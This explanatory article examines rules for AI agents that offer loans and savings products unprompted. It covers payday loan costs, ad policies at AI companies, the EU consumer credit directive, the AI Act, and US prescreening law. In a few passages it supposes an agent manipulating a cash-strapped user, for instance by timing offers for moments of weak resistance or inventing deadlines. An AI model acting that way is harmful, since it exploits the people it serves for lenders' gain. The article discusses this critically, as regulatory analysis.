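# Rules for AI Agents That Offer Credit and Financial Products Without Being Asked

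## What an unprompted financial offer from an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as reading email, searching websites, filling in forms and, with permission, making payments. During 2026 several companies let their assistants read users' bank account data, and some began selling agents that make suggestions without being asked. A program with both abilities can detect that someone will run out of money before payday, or has savings in an account that pays almost no interest, and can immediately propose a loan or a better account.

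An unprompted offer is a proposal of a specific financial product that the person did not ask for in that conversation or task. Such offers are much older than AI. American lenders have long sent prescreened offers to people they picked from credit-bureau records, and shop staff push store cards at the till. Unlike these lenders and shops, an AI agent can make the offer within an hour of a person running short of money, and in the same voice it uses for ordinary advice. Proposed rules range from a ban on unrequested credit to disclosure with a right to opt out. The disagreement is largely about when such an offer respects a person's autonomy and when it undermines it.

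### A shortfall and an idle balance

A worker who will be $180 short two weeks before payday could cover the gap with a payday loan, a small loan due in full on the borrower's next payday. At a fee of $15 for every $100 borrowed, the loan costs $27. Comparing that with other credit requires the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of borrowing, including most fees, as a share of the amount borrowed. The fee is 15% of the loan for 14 days, and a year has about 26 two-week periods, so the APR is about 391%.

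A worker who repays on time pays only the $27 fee. The 391% annual rate starts to matter if the worker cannot spare $207 on payday. Many payday lenders then let the borrower pay only the fee and renew the $180 loan for another two weeks. With five renewals, the worker pays six fees, totaling $162, over twelve weeks and still owes the original $180. This is a small debt trap, in which someone borrows repeatedly to repay or replace earlier loans, so fees accumulate and the debt persists.

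Later, the same person has $3,000 in an account that pays 0.1% interest, or $3 a year. Another account pays 4%, or $120 a year, so leaving the money where it is means earning about $117 a year less. All these figures are illustrative and don't reflect any particular lender's or bank's terms.

If the $180 is for a purchase such as a car repair, an agent might instead propose buy now, pay later (BNPL), which is short instalment credit at the point of purchase, often without interest but with possible late fees. Four payments of $45 have an APR of zero, but US rules leave late fees out of the APR, so the rate is a poor guide to what BNPL costs someone who is already short of money. Some remedies involve no financial product, such as moving the date of a bill or asking an employer for part of the wages early.

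### Four steps from a mention to a signed loan

An agent can go part or all of the way from the idea of borrowing to the debt itself. Four steps mark the distance, here with the worker's loan as the example:

1. The agent mentions a type of product: a short-term loan would cover the gap.
2. The agent recommends a named product: this lender's loan, at $15 per $100.
3. The agent presents a pre-approved offer: the lender has already screened this worker and will lend $180 for $27.
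4. The agent takes the product out: it submits the application and accepts the terms, and the $180 arrives.

A bare mention is a borderline case of an offer, because the worker has no specific product to accept. They still have to search, compare prices and fill in a form, and they can reconsider at each stage. With a pre-approved offer, there may be only one tap left. There is an important legal distinction between step four and the steps before it, because step four is the only one where someone grants credit, which means opening a loan, card or credit line rather than advertising or offering one.

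Whether an offer is unprompted does not depend on who opened the conversation. Sandeep Aujla is the finance chief of Intuit, the American software company that owns the comparison service Credit Karma, and he gives an example in *Intuit CFO talks $100 million OpenAI deal, innovation, and the road ahead* (Estrada, 2025). A customer asks ChatGPT how to get a tax refund early to cover a major expense. Intuit can then point the customer towards filing early or towards "customized loan options via Credit Karma". The customer spoke first, but they asked about their own money and did not ask for a loan, so the loan offer is unprompted.

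### Who stands behind the agent, and who pays

A lender earns interest and fees on credit, so the payday lender gains when its agent brings up the $180. A bank earns the difference between what it pays savers and what it makes with their money, so the bank that holds the $3,000 gains if its agent doesn't mention the 4% account. Some lenders are now moving into other companies' assistants. Synchrony, a large American issuer of store cards, announced a ChatGPT plugin in August 2026 that lets consumers find its savings and offers, according to PYMNTS's *Synchrony Debuts ChatGPT Plugin to Promote Offers* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026), Synchrony, the credit bureau Experian and the BNPL company Klarna are all betting that people no longer start looking for credit on a bank's own website.

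Comparison sites such as Credit Karma earn most of their money from referral fees, which lenders pay when a customer sent by the site opens an account. The site therefore has a reason to favor products that pay it well. It also has a reason to match people with products they can get, because a declined application usually earns it nothing. Intuit presents this matching as a service that spares people frequent rejections, and it does, but it also increases the site's sales. The site has both incentives whether or not the person needs to borrow.

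The operator of a general assistant can earn money from sponsors, which are companies that pay when the assistant mentions or sells their product. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. They may appear on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan, but not on the more expensive plans. Qiu and Mei (2026) explain in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that advertisers pay per thousand views or per click, and bid in an auction that weighs relevance as well as price. OpenAI therefore collects the same amount whether a click leads to a sensible loan, a ruinous one, or none. The person in the example, who is $180 short, is presumably more likely than most to be on a free plan and so to see the ads.

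In the remaining arrangement, the user pays for the tool, though the operator may have other income too. This arrangement seems to have the fewest conflicts of interest because the operator's customer is the person it advises. Meta offers its agent, Muse, in a free version and at $20 and $100 a month, with no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps. Part of that revenue is to come from transaction fees, writes Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*. A company that takes a cut of purchases has some reason to keep users buying when they are short of cash, and offering them credit is the obvious way to do that.

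One way to separate advice from selling is to ask whether the agent would make the same offer, in the same words, if nobody paid for it. Call this the commission test. Qiu and Mei give a formal version of nearly the same idea. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the context, and let π be a commercial intervention in how the system produces its output. The commercial influence is then

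P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

the probability that the system recommends x, or that the user ends up selecting it, with the intervention in place, minus the same probability without it. The "do" marks a deliberate change to the system, as in an experiment, rather than a pattern in past data. If lenders' fees raise the chance that the worker hears about a payday loan from 5% to 30%, the influence is 25 percentage points. The commission test as worded has a gap that the formula does not. It begins from an offer, so it overlooks a bank whose agent never mentions the 4% account. In the formula, that silence simply shows up as a negative number.

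### What is on sale in late 2026

Most services that handle people's finances respond only when asked. The Credit Karma app inside ChatGPT, open to logged-in users in the United States, coaches people on their credit and lets them shop for cards and loans they are more likely to get. Intuit applies a member's financial data when the member asks. On the four-step scale, the app is at the step of recommending named products, and its use of approval odds takes it partway towards a pre-approved offer. When its partnership with Intuit began, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement worth more than $100 million to extend Intuit's use of OpenAI's models. The announcement mentions no fee to OpenAI for each loan or card a user takes out.

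ChatGPT also has a finance feature, which OpenAI opened to its top-tier Pro subscribers in May 2026 and has since extended to US users on the Free plan and above. According to OpenAI, users link their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and can add their Experian credit report. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as read-only, meaning ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything in an account. The announcement includes sample answers to a user who asks for help saving a little more. The answer without linked accounts suggests, among many other things, a separate high-yield savings account, which is step one on the scale. The answer with linked accounts goes through the person's spending by category, proposes monthly caps and advises an automatic transfer of $500 a month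 to savings, but names no bank or product.

OpenAI plans to let users go from a credit card recommendation to checking their approval odds and then submitting an application, with Intuit's help and without leaving ChatGPT. This would cover most of the scale in one session, although the user would still submit the application. Chen (2026), in *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*, reported that Anthropic's rival feature, Claude Personal Finance, also reads bank accounts but has different privacy settings.

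Agents that speak first began as general helpers rather than financial tools. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented an early feature that researched topics overnight and delivered updates, with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." OpenAI later launched Dots, a set of always-on assistants, for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and opened it to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that they "find ways to help before you ask". Its household examples include catching a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. Another is noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checking the shop's price-match policy and starting a refund request once the user approves. None of the household examples is a loan or a savings account. The refund would more than cover the worker's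 $180 without any borrowing.

*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites and that Plus users in the United States now also have Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Meta's Muse works in much the same way. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes an agent that makes suggestions unprompted, negotiates bills, and checks with the person before it makes a purchase. One of the sample messages in Meta's publicity reads "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" If the message offered a cash advance instead of costumes, it would be an unprompted offer of credit, and would need only the user's approval to reach step four.

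The parts exist, but the companies market them as separate features: one for account access, one for a catalogue of loans, and one that lets the agent act without being asked. Combining them looks more like a product decision than a technical problem.

### Assistants' rules on advertising loans

An advertisement in ChatGPT is an unusual unprompted offer because the model does not make it. OpenAI labels ads, places them below the answer and runs them on systems separate from the chat model, which cannot see them by default. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers cannot shape or rank the answers. Still, a person who asks how to budget for a holiday and sees a card issuer's ad below the reply has been shown a named product they did not request.

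OpenAI loosened its rules on financial ads during 2026, after publishing the first version in March. In April it ended the default exclusion of ads from conversations about financial advice. In May it began admitting more financial brands to its ad trial, as Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reported, and in July it clarified which categories it would accept. The November 20 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* still treats financial services as restricted. Advertisers in the United States may promote products including personal loans, credit cards, mortgages, car loans and deposit accounts if OpenAI approves them case by case, and they may have to show a licence. Outside the United States, OpenAI prohibits financial ads unless it approves them.

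The policy names neither payday loans nor BNPL. A payday lender could argue that it sells personal loans, and a BNPL company could argue that it provides a payments service, both of which are permitted categories. OpenAI would decide each application, so the omission is not a loophole in itself, but an outsider cannot tell from the text how it would decide. OpenAI does bar all advertising for credit repair, debt settlement and debt assistance, probably because of fraud in those trades. It is still a little strange that a lender may be able to advertise to the worker who has renewed a loan five times when a debt-assistance service cannot.

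OpenAI has one safeguard aimed at people in the worker's position. It does not place ads in conversations that show personal vulnerability, and its examples include housing instability and "serious financial hardship". Its systems consider the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the person has disclosed a sensitive situation; a passing reference may not be enough. Someone who writes that they cannot pay the rent should therefore see no ad, but someone who asks how to make $400 last two weeks might. The policy covers what people disclose in conversation and does not mention a shortage that shows only in a linked account. With personalisation switched on, past chats and saved memories can also help determine which ad appears. OpenAI does not state in either document whether a conversation about money trouble last month can influence the ad shown with a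 conversation about holidays today.

Other companies have set different limits. Qiu and Mei compared the official positions as of May 2026. Microsoft puts ads below the answer in Copilot, with a sentence explaining how they relate to the conversation. Google runs ads above, below and in some markets within its AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results. Perplexity, an AI search company, lets people buy products directly but does not sell places in its listings. Anthropic has promised that Claude will carry no ads and no unsolicited third-party product placements, which on a plain reading also excludes paid loan offers. Meta may use people's conversations with its older assistant, Meta AI, to personalise ads across its platforms, but it promises to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems. That promise is a policy Meta could withdraw, and The Next Web points out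 that it is not a property of the system, at least until Meta ships a version whose contents the company itself cannot read.

### Autonomy, nudge and manipulation

Autonomy means understanding a choice, reasoning about it, and acting on one's own aims. An unprompted offer can support autonomy by giving people information they lack. A worker who has not noticed the coming shortfall cannot plan for it, and a saver who has never heard of the 4% account is not meaningfully choosing the one that pays 0.1%. An offer can also undermine autonomy if the person accepts a loan without understanding its cost, or accepts it because the agent has made borrowing feel like the only option.

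A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that predictably shifts behaviour without removing any options or changing their cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term. An agent nudges when it lists the cheapest remedy first, or when it fills in a suggested transfer to savings that the user can delete. Some nudging is unavoidable because the agent's designer has to put something first.

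Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. An agent would manipulate the worker if it held the loan offer back until late at night because past transactions showed weaker resistance then, or if it invented a deadline. In either case, it could still describe the loan itself accurately. Qiu and Mei's classification helps to show where such influence might enter. Its four categories, with examples from the worker's case, are product mentions (a lender's name in the reply), the framing of information (describing the shortage as a cash-flow problem that credit solves), the redirection of behaviour (a link to an application form when a call to the landlord would have been enough) and the long-term shaping of preferences (a habit of borrowing after a year of such help). Almost all ads in today's assistants are product mentions, which are the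 easiest kind to spot, whereas users may not notice framing and so cannot discount it.

The line between a nudge and manipulation is hard to draw even for the payday loan. "It costs $27" and "the APR is 391%" are both true. The $27 figure is more useful to a worker who will repay on time, but it leaves out $135 of fees for one who will renew five times. A leaflet has to give every reader the same number, whereas an agent that has seen two years of a person's transactions could make a fair guess at which kind of borrower that person is. Its operator has to decide whether to use that guess to shape the warning or the sales pitch.

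## The case for banning credit nobody asked for

The strictest proposed rule would bar agents from offering credit to anyone who has not asked for it. It would not cover savings products, because a poorly chosen savings account loses its holder some interest but does not leave them in debt, as a poorly chosen loan does. Several countries already have similar laws, though most only stop lenders from granting credit without a request, not from offering it.

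### What a request shows

Supporters of a ban treat a request as the best available evidence that someone wants credit. An agent with two years of transactions can work out that a worker will be $180 short, but it cannot tell whether the worker would rather borrow, put off a purchase or ring the landlord. A worker who asks for a loan has settled that question. In the 1960s, applying for credit could mean an interview with a credit manager, so plenty of people who wanted credit presumably never applied. Telling an assistant to find a loan takes a few seconds, so not asking is now better evidence that someone doesn't want one. It is still not conclusive, because nearly everyone has heard of loans but fewer people know which cheap ones they could get.

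Unsolicited offers also let the lender, rather than the borrower, choose the timing. A lender whose agent can read a bank balance can make its offer on the evening the money runs out. By then the person has little time to compare prices, and it may be too late for cheaper remedies, such as moving a bill's due date.

Supporters add that a mistaken loan costs more than a missed one. The running example allows a rough check. Suppose that without the $180, the worker would face a late fee or other cost of L dollars. A worker who borrows and repays on time pays $27 and avoids L. One who renews the loan five times pays $162 to avoid the same L. If p is the share of accepting workers who renew five times, and the rest repay on time, the offer does harm on average when

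p > (L − 27) / 135.

If missing the payment would cost a $50 late fee, the threshold is about 17%, so a ban does better if more than about one in six workers would get stuck. At $100, the threshold rises to about 54%. Above $162, for example if the worker can't get their car back from the garage and loses a week's wages, even someone who renews five times is better off borrowing. The claim therefore holds for small bills and expensive credit, but fails for some emergencies. Only workers who would not have borrowed without the offer count towards p, because anyone who would have asked anyway can still ask under a ban.

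A ban would also be easier to enforce. An inspector would only need to check the conversation log for a request, without having to judge whether a loan was good for the person offered it.

### The Fresno mailing and the ban of 1970

On September 18, 1958, Bank of America mailed credit cards to 60,000 residents of Fresno, California. The residents had no warning, although more than 300 merchants had already agreed to take the card, Banker & Tradesman reports. Each card came with a $500 line of credit, Berg writes in *The Fresno Drop*. Within ten months, the bank had mailed more than a million cards across California, according to 99% Invisible.

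At first, more than 20% of accounts fell behind on payments and fraud spread quickly, according to a retelling by the venture capital firm a16z (2019). But the Los Angeles Times' *Credit cards may go charging into the past* describes Norman Hockett, a Fresno resident who used his card for purchases such as a television, cleared the balance every month and never paid interest. He had not asked for the card but was evidently glad to have it.

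Banks elsewhere copied the method and, according to *Plastic Capitalism* (Vanatta, 2024), sent out tens of millions of unrequested cards between 1966 and 1970. David Kennedy, chairman of Continental Illinois Bank in Chicago, defended the practice in 1967 by arguing that his bank could not have launched its card successfully on applications alone. His argument had some merit, because merchants would not join a card plan without cardholders, and a card that few merchants accept is of little use. The argument does not apply to an agent selling loans in 2026, because the payment networks already exist.

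The banks were also careless. Vanatta reports in the magazine Financial History (2024) that an industry survey found only 54% of them checked people's credit before mailing a card, and that Congress later heard that about 80% made no adequate check. One journalist estimated that firms had mailed over 100 million unrequested cards by 1970, and stories circulated of cards going to children, pets and the dead. The National puts the losses from a 1966 mailing in Chicago at between $6 million and $12 million, and reports that the affair prompted Congress to begin regulating bank cards.

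In October 1970, after a four-year effort, Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act so that a company may issue a credit card only in response to a request or application, or to renew or replace a card the person has already accepted. The following January, the Federal Reserve announced the matching change to its own rules in *Regulation Z amended to ban unsolicited issuance of credit cards* (1971). Congress also capped a cardholder's liability for a lost or stolen card at $50.

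Fresno is the standard precedent for a ban, but it fits AI agents only loosely. The banks mailed people live credit cards, which is step four on the scale, without any request, and many had not checked whether the recipients could repay. An agent's offer would normally go to someone a lender had screened, who would still have to accept it. Mail theft also did much to discredit the mailings, and in-app offers do not carry that risk in the same form. The 20% figure is therefore a poor forecast of the effects of agents' offers. American law has banned unrequested cards for more than fifty years, but Congress left lenders free to mail unrequested offers, such as application forms and invitations.

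### British and Australian rules that reach the offer

Britain's Consumer Credit Act 1974 made it an offence to give people a "credit token", such as a credit card, that they had not asked for. In most cases the request had to be in a signed document. The rule is now in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders. In Elliott v Director General of Fair Trading (1980), a retailer had posted cards that promised immediate credit, although recipients had to meet further conditions to get it. The court still held that the cards were credit tokens. The rule therefore covered something very like a pre-approved offer, because the offer looked like a card. It is an open question whether a button marked "£150 available now" is also a token.

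Section 49 of the same Act bars a lender's representative from canvassing cash loans in person away from business premises, typically on the doorstep, unless the borrower has requested the visit in signed writing. The reasons for the ban apply rather well to an agent on a phone. In both cases, the seller turns up uninvited in a private place and knows something about the household's money. The ban does not cover the agent, however, because its wording depends on a person speaking during a visit. In May 2025, the Treasury began consulting on a reform that would replace much of the Act with FCA rules, and the first phase covered the Act's criminal offences, including canvassing. AI agents will stay outside the ban if the reform keeps the old definition of a visit, but a definition based on unrequested personal contact would include them.

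Australia went further for credit cards. From 2012, issuers needed a customer's consent before sending written invitations to raise a credit limit. Since July 2018, they have not been allowed to make such invitations in writing or by phone, even with consent. Customers can still ask for a higher limit.

In 2018, David Harris, a Commonwealth Bank customer, told Australia's Hayne Royal Commission into the financial industry that he had informed the bank of his gambling problem. The bank later invited him to raise his credit card limit anyway. He accepted, and the limit went up to about A$35,000. A rule that only required his agreement would not have helped him, so a legislator might target the invitation instead.

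Harris's case is weaker support for a ban than it first appears. The bank knew about his gambling and failed to act on it, so a duty to act on what customers disclose would also have protected him, without stopping invitations to everyone else. Hayne's staff also chose their case studies to expose misconduct, so one gambler's experience cannot show how the typical customer fared. How much people borrow when their limits rise is a separate, empirical question. A bank in 2016 could plausibly say that staff in one department had not heard what staff in another knew, but that defence is not available for an AI agent that reads every transaction, including payments to bookmakers.

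### Article 17 of the EU directive

The broadest current law of this kind is Article 17 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. It requires them to prohibit granting consumers any credit "without their prior request and explicit agreement". The Directive covers most unsecured consumer credit up to €100,000. Unlike its predecessor, it includes loans under €200, such as the worker's, and BNPL provided by a third party. A shop that offers interest-free deferred payment for its own goods can remain outside the Directive if payment is due within 50 days of delivery, or 14 days for large online sellers.

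The key word in the article is "granting". Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists what the ban should cover: pre-approved cards sent without a request, overdrafts a bank introduces on its own initiative, and increases in overdraft or card limits that the customer did not seek. It also includes credit granted in "off-premises contracts", which essentially require the seller and the consumer to meet in person, so this category covers a doorstep lender but not an app. The European Union adds that the ban should not stop lenders and intermediaries "advertising or offering credit in the course of a commercial relationship", including at the point of sale.

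Article 17 therefore applies at the fourth step of the scale but, on its face, not at the first three. If an agent applied for the $180 and accepted the terms without involving the worker, the lender that paid out would be granting credit without a request. The ban would not cover displaying a pre-approved loan with an "Apply" button.

The more natural reading of a "prior" request is that tapping "Apply" is the request and tapping "Accept" is the agreement, even if the lender made an offer first. One could argue that the request has to come before the offer, because "prior" otherwise seems to add little to "explicit agreement", since nobody can agree to a loan that the lender has already granted. But that is hard to reconcile with Recital 51, which leaves lenders free to offer credit. They could hardly be free to do so if every loan that followed from an offer were illegal. The Commission's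 2021 proposal headed the article "Ban on unsolicited credit sales", according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)347*. The adopted heading, "Ban on unsolicited granting of credit", at least makes it clearer that the ban applies when credit is granted.

A lender could try to get the consumer's request in advance through an app's terms of use. Article 43 of the Directive prevents consumers from waiving their rights, so a general clause like this should fail, but it is harder to decide whether a narrower standing permission counts as a request. Article 15 rules out pre-ticked boxes and other defaults. An agent would therefore break the rules twice if it filled in the application and treated ten minutes of silence as consent.

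Other articles do regulate the offer, without banning it:

- An advertisement for credit must carry a warning such as "Caution! Borrowing money costs money", and it must not encourage people to seek credit by suggesting that it would improve their financial situation. "This loan will get you back on your feet" probably crosses that line, while "this loan would cover the gap" may not.
- Lenders and credit intermediaries must tell consumers when a personalised offer rests on automated processing of their data, and must warn them if a loan would carry a specific risk given their finances.
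- Before lending, the lender must assess whether the borrower is likely to meet the obligations, and may lend only if the answer is yes.

The operator of an assistant counts as a credit intermediary if it is paid to present or offer loans and does more than introduce people to lenders. An operator that takes no money for mentioning a loan falls outside the definition, however persuasive its agent is.

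The affordability assessment may restrain an agent more than Article 17 does. Arroyo Amayuelas, in *A Third Directive on Consumer Credit*, sees it as a shift from trusting informed consumers to decide to requiring lenders to act in their interests. She doubts that all the fast online loans now on sale can survive, since many providers asked for little more than a current account or simple proof of income. She also argues that consumers should still be able to reach a human when a chatbot explains a loan.

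The Directive also makes a mistaken loan cheaper to undo by giving borrowers 14 days to withdraw without penalty. This is of limited use to the worker, because withdrawing means repaying the $180, which they have probably already spent.

### Which member states have acted

Member states had to adopt their national laws by November 20, 2025, a year before applying them, and most were late. According to CNA, the Cyprus news agency, the Commission sent formal notice to every state except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia, 23 in all, for failing to report that they had fully written the rules into national law. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, the Commission gave Portugal and 15 other states two more months to do so, which is the last formal step before it can take them to court.

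Member states have put the Directive into national law at different speeds. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker for compliance staff, lists Slovakia and France as having fully transposed it, France in September 2025. But France was among the 23, so the Commission evidently did not consider its notification complete. Croatia's new law took effect on November 20, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Od 20. studenog na snazi će biti novi zakon o potrošačkom kreditiranju* (2026). Austria met the same date with its Consumer Credit Act 2026. In a statement published in APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retailers' association welcomed the protection against excessive debt but complained of bureaucracy and less freedom in how people pay. Spain missed the date, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the next day. A directive does not bind private companies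 until a state turns it into national law, so a Spanish borrower cannot yet rely on Article 17 against a lender.

The reported differences between states concern timing, and none of these reports describes a state that has extended the ban to offers. Doing so would be legally awkward, because Article 42 bars states from departing from the Directive's provisions on matters it harmonises, except where it gives them a choice, and Article 17 is not among the listed choices. States may ban advertising that stresses how easily or quickly people can get credit, which would rule out much of a typical agent's pitch. But a state that wanted to ban unrequested offers themselves would have to argue that the Directive leaves that subject open. Recital 51 gives that argument some support, since it says that offers must comply with lawful national measures, but lenders would surely challenge the ban.

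### The AI Act and people short of money

The EU's AI Act addresses the offer more directly. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition applies where the aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibition can apply at any step of the scale, including to operators that are neither lenders nor paid intermediaries.

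An authority acting against a lending agent would first have to show that the person was vulnerable in the Act's sense. Its recitals give people in extreme poverty as an example. Being $180 short before payday is common and might not qualify. A worker on the fifth renewal of a loan would be more likely to qualify. The authority would then need evidence that the agent exploited the vulnerability, such as records showing that a near-empty account triggered the offer, or that the operator had trained the agent on which moments produced the most acceptances. The case would be much harder to prove if the agent showed everyone the same loan on the first of the month.

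To establish material distortion, the authority would want to compare how many people accept the loan when it is offered at the low point with how many accept the same loan at a neutral time. This is close to the measure of commercial influence that Qiu and Mei proposed, and only the operator is likely to have the data. The authority would not have to prove intent, because the effect is enough. The last requirement is significant harm. A single $27 fee would hardly meet it, but the recitals recognise harm that accumulates, so $162 in fees on a $180 loan might, especially if the same person borrows this way several times a year.

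The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices include a similar example, in which an algorithm targets advertising for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in severe financial difficulty. The recitals, however, exclude common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, that comply with the law. A lender whose loan passes the affordability check and carries every required warning would rely heavily on that exclusion. Article 5 therefore looks capable of stopping an operator that seeks out desperate people, but it is unlikely to stop an ordinary loan offer that happens to reach someone on a bad day.

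### The cheaper loan an agent could not mention

A full ban on unrequested offers would also harm some people. Suppose the worker has used the payday lender three times this year and is about to do so again. The agent has access to records of the earlier payments and could point the worker to a credit union, a lender owned by its members, that would lend $180 at 28% a year. Over two weeks, that loan would cost about $2 instead of the $27 the payday lender charges. The worker never asks about alternatives because they assume nobody else would lend to them. A literal ban would forbid the agent to correct that assumption, so the worker would borrow from the payday lender again.

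EU lawmakers recognised the problem in the related case of customers who regularly overdraw without an agreed facility. In Recital 63 of the Directive, they called on banks to approach these customers without waiting to be asked, offer them advice on cheaper alternatives where it is available, and direct them to debt advisers.

Supporters of a ban have a fairly good reply, which is that the agent could still warn the worker about the shortfall and answer any questions that followed. "You will be about $180 short on the 14th" is information about the worker's own account. If the worker then asks how to borrow the money, the agent can compare every lender it has information on, including the credit union. The ban would hurt only people who receive the warning, would benefit from a loan, and still don't ask.

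The reply depends on what counts as a request. In the earlier example, Intuit's customer asked how to get a tax refund early, and the company saw an opening for a loan. A worker who replies "What can I do?" has invited suggestions but has not clearly asked for credit. A workable rule might let the agent mention borrowing as one of several options, then name a particular loan only if the worker says they want to look at borrowing, which adds one short exchange.

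Warnings could also turn into sales pitches. An agent that writes "You will be $180 short, but I can fix that tonight if you ask me how" has not offered credit, but it has prompted the user to ask for it. An operator paid by lenders would have an incentive to test different warnings until it found the one that made the most people ask. The ban would need to cover this, for example by limiting unrequested warnings to the amount, the date and remedies that don't involve borrowing.

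Alternatively, lawmakers could let an agent interrupt to offer a loan that costs less than one the person already has or is about to take. This would allow the credit union's offer. It would also create a loophole familiar to debt sellers, since a consolidation loan can lower the monthly payment but cost more in total because it runs longer. Lawmakers would have to base the exception on total cost in money, including likely renewals. Someone would then have to judge which loan is better for the borrower, and the ban would lose much of the simplicity that was a reason to adopt it.

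Under the rule on warnings, with no exception for cheaper loans, the agent would tell the worker on the 1st that they were heading for a $180 gap on the 14th and that the electricity company might move the bill's due date. If the worker asked about borrowing, the agent would show the credit union's $2 charge next to the payday lender's $27 and note that five renewals would bring the payday lender's fees to $162. If the worker did not ask, they might well go back to the payday lender out of habit. Under Article 17 alone, the agent could wait until the 14th and offer the already approved payday loan first, provided the lender had checked that the worker could repay and the worker tapped both buttons. Under either rule, the agent could still point out, once the worker had saved $3,000, that another account pays 4%.

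## The case for allowing offers with disclosure and a right to opt out

A disclosure rule would let an agent offer a loan without being asked, as long as it labels the message as an offer, states what the loan costs and lets the person opt out of further offers. American law has treated mailed credit offers roughly this way for decades. Supporters of the rule accept that some people will borrow unwisely. They think a ban would do more harm because some people would never learn about offers that could help them, such as a worker who keeps returning to a payday lender because nobody mentions the credit union.

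### Overpaying without knowing it

A worwho takes out three loans a year from the payday lender and repays them on time pays $81, while the credit union would charge about $6 for the same loans. The worker could probably find the credit union's loan with an hour of searching, but people rarely search for something they assume they can't get. The saver with $3,000 at 0.1% has even less reason to look, because they never get a bill for the $117 of interest they didn't earn. Supporters think an offer respects a person's autonomy if that person can see who is making it and what it costs, because it adds an option without removing any others.

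The US Federal Trade Commission's guide *What To Know About Prescreened Offers* is for people who want to stop credit offers, but it also gives reasons to keep receiving them. The offers help people compare costs, may have better terms than those open to the public, and are the only way to get some products.

Supporters also see unsolicited offers as an important way for new lenders to compete. The bank that holds someone's current account can see their wages and bills. A rival can't, and would waste much of its advertising on people who are happy with their current lender or would fail its credit checks. In 2003, Congress told the Federal Reserve Board to study how further limits on unsolicited offers would affect consumers. The Washington Times (2004) reported the Board's conclusion that further limits would reduce competition and raise prices. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy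 group, saw the volume of mailed offers as a sign of how aggressively banks were marketing cards. The Board studied letters, which people can set aside for a week, so its conclusion is weaker support for letting an AI agent make an offer on the night someone runs out of money.

In the United States, a disclosure rule would also be easier to defend under the Constitution than a ban. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 Central Hudson decision, a government that restricts truthful advertising for a lawful product must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The Court has since let governments require factual disclosures under a more lenient test. A ban on loan offers would have to pass the stricter one, and a court might well ask why a label and an opt-out would not be enough.

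### How American prescreening works

The Fair Credit Reporting Act normally stops a lender from looking at the credit record of someone who has not applied for anything. Prescreening is an exception, and it works in five steps:

1. The lender sets its criteria. Experian's *How to Opt Out of Preapproved Credit Offers* gives a geographic area and a range of credit scores as examples.
2. A credit bureau searches its files and returns the names of people who match. Alternatively, the lender supplies a list of names and the bureau picks out those who qualify. The search leaves a mark on each person's credit report but does not lower their score.
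3. The lender makes each person a "firm offer", which it must honour if the person still meets the criteria. It may check that they do.
4. The lender includes a notice of the right to opt out in each written offer. The FTC's *Prescreen Opt-Out Disclosure* (2005) requires a short notice in the main promotional document and a longer explanation elsewhere.
5. The person accepts, ignores the offer or opts out. The bureaus run one website and one phone number for opting out, which stops the lists for five years. Opting out permanently also takes a signed form.

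A lender must make a firm offer of credit in exchange for seeing private records. Without that condition, a company could search credit files for people in difficulty and send them whatever it liked. In Cole v. U.S. Capital (2004), a federal appeals court considered a mailing that guaranteed as little as $300 of credit towards a car. It held that a firm offer must have some real value to the consumer and not just be a pretext for a sales pitch. According to the *Mortgage Trigger Briefing Paper* (2022) from the Consumer Data Industry Association, the credit bureaus' trade body, a mortgage broker must also have a contract that binds a lender to honour the offer. An assistant's operator that used prescreened lists would be in much the same position, because it too has no loans of its own to give.

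A firm offer of credit can still be bad for the person who receives it. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Tired of Receiving Unwanted Credit Card Offers?* objects that lenders send these offers without really assessing whether the person can afford the loan. A credit score reflects how someone has handled past debts, but it is a poor guide to whether repaying $207 on payday would leave enough for food. Federal law requires card issuers to consider a person's ability to pay before opening an account, but has no equivalent requirement for payday loans. An agent could improve on the mailings because it can see income and spending and could hold back any offer that would leave the account empty again.

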